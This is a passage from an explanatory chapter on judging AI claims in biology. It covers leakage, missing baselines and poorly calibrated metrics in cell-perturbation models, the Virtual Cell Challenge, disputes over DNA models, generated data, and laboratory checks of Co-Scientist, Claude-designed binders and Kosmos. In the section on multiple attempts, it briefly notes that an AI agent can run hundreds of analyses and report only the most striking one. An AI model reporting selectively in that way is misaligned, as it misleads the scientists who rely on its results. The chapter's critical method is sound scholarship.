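In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton surveyed the literature and found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They also redid several studies that had used machine learning to predict civil wars. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than a decades-old statistical method.

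Leakage persists partly because a clean split is hard to make. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the blind contest that made AlphaFold famous needed a funded committee to do this well, while most teams have to do it alone. If there is a leak, the test score no longer shows how the model will do on something new, though its predictions may still be right.

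### When the comparison is too easy

If 95 per cent of the mutations in a test are harmless, a program that answers "harmless" every time is right 95 per cent of the time. A model that scores 94 per cent on the same test does worse than that program, so its high score is not evidence that it has learned anything useful. Researchers may miss this if they leave the trivial program out of the comparison.

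The best-known case of a missing baseline in recent biology concerns two cell models, scGPT and scFoundation. Their makers reported that the models could predict how a cell's gene activity changes when a scientist alters one or two genes.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested that claim in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in Nature Methods. They compared four deliberately simple methods with seven deep-learning models: the foundation models scGPT and scFoundation, three other foundation models that researchers can adapt to the task (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and two other deep-learning programs, GEARS and CPA.

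| Baseline | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No change | The cell stays exactly as it was |
| Additive | The effects of two single changes, added together |
| Mean | The average response to all the changes in the training data |
| Linear model | A weighted combination of short numerical descriptions of the genes |

One test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The team trained each model on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then asked it to predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random halves. The additive baseline uses only the single-gene results:

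predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − activity in untreated cells

If a gene reads 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is active and 6 when B is active, the formula gives 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. (The readings are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the effects.) The team then measured each method's error as the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes:

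error = √ Σ (predicted − observed)²

Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive formula.

Adding up known effects doesn't tell a biologist much, because the interesting pairs of gene changes are those whose combined effect differs from the sum. The team found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible cases. None of the models was better at finding them than the no-change baseline, which flags an interaction wherever the two separate effects add up to something large. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had altered.

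The other test used three datasets from two human cell lines to measure how well models predicted the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in their training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat the mean or the linear model. A linear model first trained on gene-alteration experiments in a different cell line beat every other method. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little, which suggests that the models lacked the right kind of data.

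Weak comparisons may explain why earlier papers reported success. The linear model in scGPT's benchmark appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene, so it was easy to beat. Some papers also compared their models with CPA on unseen genes, a task CPA was not designed for.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took steps to make their comparison fair. They asked the models' makers to review their code. CPA's makers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the team reported the original version. UCE has no built-in way to simulate a change, so they gave it the true measured values for the altered genes, even though this could leak information in its favour. The study still has limits. It covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's makers had deliberately left out of their training data. The team also kept experiments in which the intended change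 might not have worked. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working independently at the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

### When the metric rewards the average

Defenders of the models replied that the metrics were at fault. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argued that common metrics reward mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer to every question.

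One popular metric is the correlation between each gene's predicted and observed change from untreated cells. Suppose the laboratory procedure itself stresses every altered cell. Each gene's measured change then has a shared part, caused by the stress, and a specific part, caused by altering a particular gene. If the shared part has a variance (a measure of spread across genes) of 9, the specific part has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then a model that predicts only the shared part will have a correlation with the observed change of √(9/10), or about 0.95. Yet its prediction would be the same whichever gene was altered, so it is useless for choosing between them.

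Squared error has a different weakness in that it can rank an uninformative model above a better one. Suppose a model detects the specific part, but its estimates carry random error with a variance of 2. Its average squared error is 2 per gene, compared with only 1 for a model that ignores the specific part.

Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found the same weakness in real experiments. On ten datasets, two methods that only computed averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. The team proposed judging each prediction by how well it distinguishes one gene change from the others. Their finding means that the models' earlier high scores were no better evidence of how well they predict than their later low scores.

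In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets. They used each metric to score a positive control, which stands in for a very good prediction, and a negative control, which stands in for an uninformative one. A metric that can't separate the two is badly calibrated. Squared error and the correlation described above often failed this check, while metrics that compare rankings or give more weight to the genes that respond passed it. On the metrics that passed, the deep-learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes even the additive one.

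Huber's group took the objection seriously. In slides for an EMBL (2025) industry workshop, they presented both proposals and explained how differences between altered and untreated cells inflate the correlation.

Better metrics have not settled the argument. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, an April 2026 preprint, tries again to calibrate the metrics, using seven datasets and a graded series of linear models as baselines. It reports that complex models, including foundation models, often still fail to beat the linear ones by a meaningful margin. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still open and advises researchers to choose metrics that fit the intended use.

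A drug company usually starts with a gene whose activity it wants to lower and looks for an intervention that will lower it. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) explains why a score pooled across all genes doesn't measure whether a model can choose that intervention. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance and others to almost none, so a model can get a good pooled score just by distinguishing these two kinds of gene. To test whether it can choose an intervention, researchers have to score how well it ranks the interventions for each gene separately, then average the results. A model with a good pooled score may do no better than chance on this test.

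Google DeepMind's researchers designed their newest cell model to address the criticism. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million cells and then taught to predict how each response differs from the average one. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49 per cent of the signal that could be recovered given the noise in the experiments. The average response alone recovered 33 per cent, and the best published rival that covers a similar range of experiments recovered 31 per cent. Other groups still need to repeat the comparison, because the developers chose the benchmark themselves. But the developers included the baseline against which earlier models had done badly, and a model that beats it by 16 points has probably learned something specific to individual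 perturbations.

### What the Virtual Cell Challenge found

The Arc Institute, the California research organisation behind Evo 2, runs an annual contest on this problem and withholds the answers from contestants. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* gives a frank account of the first round, in which more than 1,200 teams tried to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when experimenters turn down one gene at a time.

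Arc used three metrics. One measured the average error across all genes, and almost every model did worse than the baseline on it. The leaderboard did not penalise scores below the baseline, so leading teams could ignore that metric and work on the other two. Another metric measured whether a model's predictions for different genes could be told apart, and contestants found they could raise this score by making every predicted change larger. The third-placed team tuned a scaling factor for this purpose.

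The winners, from the company BioMap, told Arc that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. They therefore fed their neural network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments. Arc concluded that models did not yet beat naive baselines consistently, although it saw clear progress in identifying which genes respond. Lapierre, a contestant, wrote in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the metrics had substantial problems, but praised Arc for attempting the contest.

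Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a second round with six metrics and a harder task. Teams had to predict how cells responded when Arc altered them, in cell types whose responses Arc had never released. They received measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of genes, and could train on any other data.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results released in November, compares the leading entries. The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using public data that they had cleaned and combined from 128 studies. The top five teams all looked up what happened when someone turned down the same gene in another kind of cell, then adjusted the result. They could do this because nearly all of the 300 test genes already appeared in public experiments on other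 cells. The contest rules allowed it, so this was not leakage, but it means the scores measure how well the teams could carry a known result over to new cells. That is easier than predicting the effect of a change that nobody has tried.

The models were only moderately good at predicting how responses differ between cell lines. When Arc compared responses to the same gene change in different cell lines, the true responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten best models on the validation data predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They made different cells look too much alike and missed much of what distinguishes a brain tumour cell from other cells. David Burke, who sits on Arc's AI advisory board, said that the models still added little to a real measurement from another cell line.

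Small differences in rank mean even less. Teams had to turn their predicted averages into simulated single cells, and the choice of method alone could shift a score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place. Illumina (2026) credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large private collection of gene-alteration experiments. That explanation is plausible given the size of its lead, and it fits the Nature Methods finding that such experiments help more than general cell data.

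### When the thing sought is rare

A model can have a clean test set, a strong baseline and a sensible metric and still be wrong nearly every time it reports a find. This happens when real cases are rare among the candidates. The quantity that matters to a biologist holding a list of the model's picks is precision, the share of them that are real:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

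Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 work. A model finds 90 per cent of the ones that work and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 compounds that work and 4,995 that don't.

precision = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018

A model can be 95 per cent accurate, meaning that 95 per cent of all its answers are correct, even though only about 1.8 per cent of the compounds it flags are real hits. This can happen when only one compound in 1,000 is a hit. A program that rejected every compound in such a set would be 99.9 per cent accurate but find nothing.

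If 10,000 of the 100,000 compounds work, the same model correctly flags 9,000 and wrongly flags 4,500, so two thirds of its flags are right. Researchers often build test sets with similar numbers of positive and negative examples, and precision on such a set can be far higher than in practice.

AUROC, the most common score in this field, hides the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the real cases are. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model's scores for real and useless compounds follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.98, which most readers would consider nearly perfect.

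The model is still useful. A compound that it flags is almost 18 times as likely to work as one picked at random, and the laboratory can test 5,085 compounds instead of 100,000 while missing ten good ones. The enthusiasts' argument that AI helps by choosing what to test still holds. But a company that announced 5,085 discoveries would be overclaiming, since about 98 per cent of them would be false. For half of the flagged compounds to work, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

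In the validation data for the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, turning down one gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 other genes enough for the experiment to detect. Illumina's winning model typically predicted about 500 changes. Even if those had included all 44, fewer than one in ten would have matched a measured change. Some of the others may be real effects too weak for the experiment to detect, but a biologist couldn't tell which.

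### The dispute over DNA models

Test scores are also central to the dispute over models that make predictions from DNA. The two best known are Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences alone, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements on that stretch. Their developers say the models can predict the effects of mutations that nobody has studied.

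The computational biologist Steven Salzberg, in *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, rejects these claims. Salzberg works at Johns Hopkins University and has spent years writing against pseudoscience. His argument runs as follows:

1. Heart cells and neurons contain the same DNA but behave differently, so nobody can predict how genes behave from DNA alone. The claims are biologically implausible.
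2. Billions of mutations are possible, and testing even a few takes slow and costly experiments that no one will run. The claims are therefore largely impossible to disprove, and nobody has independently verified the predictions.
3. The makers can't look inside their models to find out what they have learned. Their papers offer no insight into human biology, and no DNA model has yet done more than repeat what biologists already knew.

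He concludes that the makers, who know more about machine learning than about genetics, believe their own claims too readily. He compares the reasoning to that behind homeopathy and acupuncture, though he grants that the AI claims are less obviously implausible.

The point about heart cells and neurons is true, but AlphaGenome does not rely on DNA alone. It learned from measurements in many kinds of cell, and its predictions are specific to them. Researchers studying a blood-group gene, for instance, use it to predict effects in a particular line of blood cells. It can't do this for a kind of cell missing from its training data. Salzberg's objection applies more strongly to Evo 2, which has no information about cell types. But Evo 2's mutation scores rest on the idea that a change that has rarely survived evolution is probably harmful somewhere in the body, which a model can learn from sequences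 alone. The scores don't show which organ would be harmed.

In his claim about disproof, Salzberg confuses an untested prediction with an untestable one. Researchers can learn how often a model is right by testing a few thousand fairly chosen mutations, just as pollsters question only a sample of voters. The experiments are also less rare than he suggests. In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026), researchers measured the effects of many DNA variants at once and also ran AlphaGenome on them. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (2026) pairs the model's predictions for the blood-group gene RHD with laboratory tests.

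He is closer to the truth about independent verification, though he overstates his point. The developers' own paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), reports that AlphaGenome beat the strongest outside model in 22 of 24 comparisons on stretches of the genome left out of its training data. Outside researchers have since published tests with more mixed results.

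*DeepVRegulome* (2025) compared AlphaGenome with the paper's own program on 52 shared DNA-binding factors. AlphaGenome had the higher average AUROC, 0.728 against 0.661. Because this result comes from a competitor, it is good evidence that AlphaGenome's lead is real. But the lead is modest, and 0.728 is well short of reliable. The advantage came mainly from factors with few positive examples. Among factors with at least 200, the gap shrank to 0.028, which could be due to chance.

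Restricted access to a model can limit independent verification. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* (2026) could test AlphaGenome on only one of its tasks, telling disease-causing mutations from harmless ones, because Google had not yet fully released the model and the terms of its online service barred large-scale evaluations. On that task, a combination of two smaller models beat AlphaGenome, although they read only 10,000 letters of DNA at a time and AlphaGenome reads a million. The evaluation of the smaller models used AlphaGenome's method of scoring mutations, which the paper praised.

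Evo 2 does worse against specialised rivals. *RAGenome* (2026), by the developers of another DNA model, compared several DNA models on predicting the effects of mutations, using AUROC.

| Model | What it learns from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPN-Star | Aligned DNA from related species | 0.92 |
| GPN-MSA | Aligned DNA from related species | 0.90 |
| RAGenome | Related sequences that it retrieves | 0.87 |
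| Evo 2 | DNA from all domains of life, without alignment | 0.80 |
| NT-MS | DNA from more than 850 species, without alignment | 0.57 |

Evo 2 is clearly better than guessing, so Salzberg is wrong if he means that such models don't work. But geneticists were comparing the same gene across species long before foundation models, and models that use this method do the job better. These comparison models struggle to find genes in raw DNA because they see only short stretches of it. None of the scores justifies a claim to predict the effects of almost any mutation. A person carries four to five million differences from the reference genome, and very few of them cause disease, so even a model with an AUROC of 0.92 would wrongly flag many harmless differences for each harmful one it found.

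Salzberg's charge that nobody can see what the models have learned is partly out of date. Evo 2's developers worked with the company Goodfire to find patterns inside the model that match known features, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Outsiders can also probe the model by experiment. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) disrupted stretches of DNA that help the molecule fold inside the nucleus, then compared how Evo 2 scored these disruptions and matched random changes. If the model had learned about folding, its scores should fall more for the disruptions. These methods mostly reveal whether a model has picked up facts that biologists already know, so they don't meet Salzberg's demand for new insight.

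The best evidence that these models can do more than repeat known facts comes from bacteria. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025), researchers gave earlier versions of Evo the DNA that normally surrounds a certain kind of gene. The models then wrote new genes, not found in nature, to fit that DNA, and some worked in the laboratory. But these models had trained on DNA from bacteria and other simple microbes, whose genes tend to sit beside others with related functions. Human genes mostly don't, so the result is weak evidence of how well such models predict the effects of mutations in people.

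Salzberg advises scientists to ask, before announcing a result, whether the data have a less exciting explanation. The DNA models' results often do, because evolution conserves important sequences and a smaller model can detect this too. His objection to scientists who build a tool and then look for problems to solve with it is less convincing, since biology has gained a good deal from that approach, as with microscopes.

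### How generated data can create an effect

In all these cases, somebody can compare a model's prediction with a measurement. The comparison is no longer a valid test when the measurements include the model's own output.

Generative models can produce artificial data that resemble real experiments, and biologists have several reasons to want them. Measurements of single cells are full of gaps, patients are scarce, and artificial controls could spare laboratory animals. Suppose a team measures a gene in 10 cells from patients and 10 from healthy people. By luck, the patients' average is higher by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual cells vary. The uncertainty of that difference is

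standard error = √(2/n) = √(2/10) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

The difference is only about 1.1 times its uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the team should not draw a conclusion from it.

Now the team trains a generative model on the 20 cells and has it produce 1,000 artificial cells for each group. The model copies the accidental gap. With n = 1,000, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.045, and the difference is 11 times as large. The result would look almost certain in a statistical test, because the test counts each artificial cell as a separate observation, even though these cells contain no information beyond the original 20.

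Using a model to fill in missing measurements can create false findings. A model that has learned from older studies that a gene tends to be more active in patients than in healthy people will fill in higher values for patients. Researchers who then compare the two groups will find a difference that the model put there. The review *From descriptive to generative* (2026) describes this danger in maps of gene activity across tissue, where readings are sparse, and calls for independent validation before anyone treats a filled-in signal as a discovery.

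In August 2026 the website ScienceAlert brought the issue to a wider audience. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, reported on an article by Thomas Burger, a computational biologist in Grenoble. The headline might suggest that Burger had caught an AI inventing a discovery. In fact Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, which appeared in the journal Patterns in January, offers an opinion and a set of reasoned cases, with no experiment. ("Omics" refers to measuring thousands of genes or proteins at once.)

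Burger explains that an ordinary prediction aims for the most likely value, while a generative model has to produce varied examples, including unusual ones. Nobody can draw a sharp line between an unusual but realistic example and an invented one. People notice a hand with six fingers in a generated image, but no expert can spot a few impossible values at a glance among 20,000 gene readings.

He therefore distinguishes uses of AI by what researchers do with the output. When they use a model to pick compounds for testing, an invented result wastes their time and money, much as a bad idea from a colleague would. When they use generated data as evidence, an invented result can go straight into the conclusion. He told ScienceAlert that the usual danger is "real data having been corrupted by hallucination" during a long chain of processing, where the investigator may never notice. AlphaFold 3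 can invent structure in parts of a protein that have none, but it usually gives those parts a low confidence score, which can warn researchers.

Burger thinks that artificial data can be safe even as evidence if researchers use them only for the comparison group. If the model adds too much variation to the controls, he argues, real effects become harder to detect, and researchers miss discoveries without making false ones. This holds only if the model errs towards too much variation, and the predictions of the cell models in the Nature Methods study varied much less than real cells did. Controls that are too uniform make ordinary patients look abnormal, which produces false discoveries. A team can guard against this by repeating its analysis on the measured values alone, with the number of real patients or cells as the sample size. If the effect disappears, either the generated data created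 it or the experiment was too small to show it, and the team needs new measurements to find out which.

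## What a laboratory confirmation does and does not show

Companies and journalists often write that a laboratory has "confirmed" an AI's prediction. The word can refer to one good result in a dish or to a trial in hundreds of patients. To judge a confirmation, a reader needs to know what effect the experimenters measured, what they compared it with, and how many candidates they tried.

### Grades of confirmation

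The table grades the possible evidence for an imagined leukaemia drug that an AI has suggested.

| Grade | What the experimenters found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Single hit | The drug killed leukaemia cells in one experiment | Whether it would do so again |
| Replicated effect | It did so in repeat experiments, ideally in another laboratory | Whether the effect depends on the dose |
| Dose response | More of the drug killed more cells | How it kills them, and whether a patient could tolerate that much |
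| Mechanism | The drug kills cells by blocking a particular protein | Whether this happens in a living body |
| Effect in animals | Treated mice with leukaemia lived longer | Whether people respond as mice do |
| Effect in patients | Patients on the drug lived longer in a randomised trial | Rare side effects |

A dose response is stronger evidence than a single reading, because a contaminated sample or a bad batch of cells rarely produces an effect that grows steadily with the dose. It also lets researchers compare drugs by their IC50, the concentration that cuts the cells' growth or survival by half. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Researchers usually state it in nanomolar (nM), or billionths of a mole per litre.

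A good experiment includes untreated cells as a control and also a positive control, a substance already known to work, to show that the test can detect an effect. If the positive control fails, a negative result means little. A cancer drug also needs to be tested on other kinds of cell, because a substance that kills leukaemia cells may be toxic to all cells, as bleach is.

A claim about an AI system also needs a baseline, in this case the candidates a specialist or a random draw would have picked.

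### The number of attempts

By convention, biologists usually accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5 per cent chance of passing and a 95 per cent chance of failing. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. So the chance of at least one false success is

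1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A press release could accurately describe the experiment on the one drug that passed, but a system with no skill would also produce a drug that passed in almost two out of three such attempts.

The simplest remedy is to test the successful drug again. A useless drug has a 1 in 400 chance of passing two independent tests, so the chance that any of the 20 passes both is about 5 per cent. Researchers can also set a stricter threshold from the start, but both remedies require them to count every attempt. An AI agent makes the attempts harder to count because it can run hundreds of analyses on a dataset in an afternoon and report only the most striking one.

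### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Google posted its leukaemia results as a preprint in 2025. Nature published the reviewed version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, in May 2026. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat cancers they were not approved for. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists reviewed the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five to test in the laboratory.

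Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of AML cells. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nM. It was weaker in one of the four AML cell lines, and the non-leukaemia control cells tolerated much more of it.

These drugs had already been tested or proposed for AML. An earlier phase 2 trial had tested binimetinib alone in heavily treated patients, with limited benefit, and Co-Scientist proposed trying it in newly diagnosed patients instead. Researchers had proposed pacritinib for AML in 2011. The successes show that Co-Scientist can find promising leads in the literature, with oncologists making the final choice.

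The team then ran a harder test, asking for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML, and experts selected the top three. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. KIRA6 worked, but very unevenly.

| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | Slightly more sensitive |
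| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 nM | |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | About a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | About a tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap, which they think points to a possible treatment window, but it comes from the best of four cell lines. In two of the others, a dose large enough to halve the leukaemia cells would have harmed the control cells more. The gap may be real, since AML is a varied disease and KG-1a cells resemble its more primitive forms. To find out, researchers would have to test more leukaemias of that type and healthy bone marrow.

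KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so nobody knows what dose a patient could tolerate. Its mechanism is also uncertain. Co-Scientist proposed it because it blocks a protein called IRE1α, but Mahameed and colleagues found in 2019 that it also strongly inhibits KIT, a protein that drives growth in many leukaemias. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by removing IRE1α from the cells and seeing whether the drug still kills them.

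The experiments meet the standard for a dose response, with three independent repeats. Their main weakness is that they have no comparator. Half of the eight single drugs worked, but many drugs kill cultured leukaemia cells at some dose, and nobody tested a random handful from the list of 2,300 alongside them. The liver experiment was better designed in this respect because it compared the system's choices with Gary Peltz's own.

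Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in KG-1a cells some interfered with each other.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". In the Co-Scientist paper, Google's researchers call their validation preliminary. Their results support the modest claim that the system can propose drugs worth testing in cells, and the researchers mostly keep to that claim.

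### Claude's protein binders

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a protein and blocking it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) is the company's technical account.

Two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran freely available design programs for 24 or 48 hours at a time and delivered 30 ranked designs for each target. Anthropic sent every design to two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, without telling them which model made it or how Claude ranked it. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and washed the target protein over it at five concentrations. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company tested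 1,260 designs in less than three weeks.

Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27 per cent. At least one design bound to 14 of the targets. A sixteenth target protein clumped together and gave no readable result. Counting its 120 designs as failures would lower the hit rate to 25 per cent.

This is good evidence of binding. To count as a binder, a design had to produce a signal that rose with concentration, and the laboratories agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both had measured. Anthropic wrote its rule for combining their results after seeing them, so it could have chosen a favourable one, but the rule added only 18 binders to Adaptyv's own count of 336. None of the 90 designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, but a known binder did, so the test worked and the designs failed. For another target, latent GDF-8, the test ran without controls, so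 those results deserve less confidence.

The binders are not yet medicines, which Shanehsazzadeh calls the study's chief limitation. Nobody determined the structure of any design attached to its target, so the positions shown in the report are predictions. Nobody tested whether a binder blocks its target, and a protein can bind to a spot where it has no effect. Adaptyv, which sells such tests, lists what a drug candidate would still have to show, including stability, ease of manufacture, the intended effect in living cells, and safety and benefit in animals and people.

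### Was the comparison with other hit rates fair?

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, compares Claude's hit rates with the "10 to 15%" it calls typical today. According to a footnote, the company calculated this range from Proteinbase, a public database of protein designs. The comparison is not like for like, because hit rates depend heavily on the target. Three easy targets accounted for 175 of Claude's 354 binders, and its hit rate on the other twelve was 17 per cent.

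Hit rates also depend on the method and the type of molecule. *Latent-X* (2025) reports hit rates above 90 per cent for small ring-shaped proteins on every target tested, with 30 to 100 designs per target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa*, one of the programs Claude used, reached up to 63.5 per cent in a campaign against 133 targets. These are the developers' own figures, and the second is a best result, not an average. But they show that a database average can understate what the best current tools achieve.

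A better comparison uses the six targets for which Adaptyv had run open contests, because Adaptyv measured the contest entries in the same laboratory with the same method.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 | 36 of 94 |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 | 9 of 245 |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 | 6 of 100 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 | 69 of 666 |
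| EGFR | 10 of 90 | 20 of 284 |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 | 1 of 106 |

Claude did clearly better on the first four, but the differences on EGFR and 15-PGDH could easily be due to chance. Adaptyv nevertheless wrote that Claude beat the hit rates of all its contests, and highlighted a more than threefold advantage on 15-PGDH, where each side had one binder.

Claude also had advantages that many contestants lacked. The contests were open to beginners as well as experts, and entrants had different budgets. Anthropic allowed Claude up to $10,000 of computing for each single-target campaign and gave it a reading list that included results from four of the contests.

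One direct comparison avoids most of these problems. Anthropic had the winning design from the RBX1 contest made again and measured alongside Claude's. Claude's best design bound about eleven times as tightly.

The announcement also said that Claude designs binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". The technical report does not support this. Shanehsazzadeh writes that the company ran no matched campaign by human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat an expert with the same tools and budget. By the definition used here, the announcement overclaimed. The narrower claim, that an AI agent can run a design campaign and find binders for most well-studied targets, is well supported.

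### The Kosmos audit

Outsiders can also check an AI's claims by reanalysing the data it used. Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, searches the literature and analyses existing datasets. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos picked with thousands of random choices from the same data.

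Kosmos generated the hypothesis that the activity of a cell's DNA-repair genes before radiation predicts how strongly the cell responds through p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40). Random sets of five genes did at least as well 76 per cent of the time.

Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, which goes too far. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. No result from four lines could have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The audit therefore provided no good evidence against Kosmos's claim, though Kosmos had no good evidence for it either.

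The next hypothesis was that the activity of two genes before radiation, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells respond to it. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched. The auditors count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

That verdict is also too generous, because it rests on the same data that Kosmos analysed. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, so if Kosmos searched thousands of genes for strong correlations, it was bound to find some this strong. A fair test would use new cell lines. A laboratory would have to alter CDO1 to show that the gene controls the response.

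The last hypothesis was a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients its concordance, the chance that it ranks two patients in the right order, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Fewer than 2 per cent of random 12-gene sets did as well. But 37 per cent of random sets did at least as well on the hazard ratio, which measures how fast the risk rises with the score. The auditors call the result uncertain. Concordance is probably the fairer measure, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients. Even so, a concordance of 0.61 is too low to guide treatment.

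Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. The audit's lasting contribution is its method, which is inexpensive and would catch many false claims before anyone tested them in the laboratory.

### What thousands of scientists thought of AI's ideas

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger study that examined ideas before any test. The team contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, about two thirds of which were in biology. They used an AI model to extract the scientific puzzle from each paper and removed text that would give away the paper's hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses for the same puzzles.

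On a scale from 1 to 9, each author rated five AI-generated hypotheses about their own work for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

The main finding is that the models rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 91 per cent of the cases where human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. This matters because every control tests the rival explanation that nothing will happen. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this tendency from journals, which publish few negative results.

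The models were also poor at judging ideas. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 or less. They rated almost every idea fairly high, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own.

This weakness could affect Co-Scientist, which ranks its ideas in a tournament with AI judges. Experts' preferences seemed to agree with the tournament's ranking on 11 research questions, but Gottweis and colleagues say this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

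The scientists' ratings were also biased toward probable ideas over novel ones and toward ideas close to their own work over unfamiliar ones. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI ideas even when they rated them as highly as junior scientists did. All the scientists knew that the ideas came from an AI, and they rated no human ideas for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether AI ideas are worse than human ones. The study also used general-purpose models that answered once, not systems that revise their proposals over many rounds. Nobody tested any of the hypotheses in a laboratory.

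### Can a wrong hypothesis be useful?

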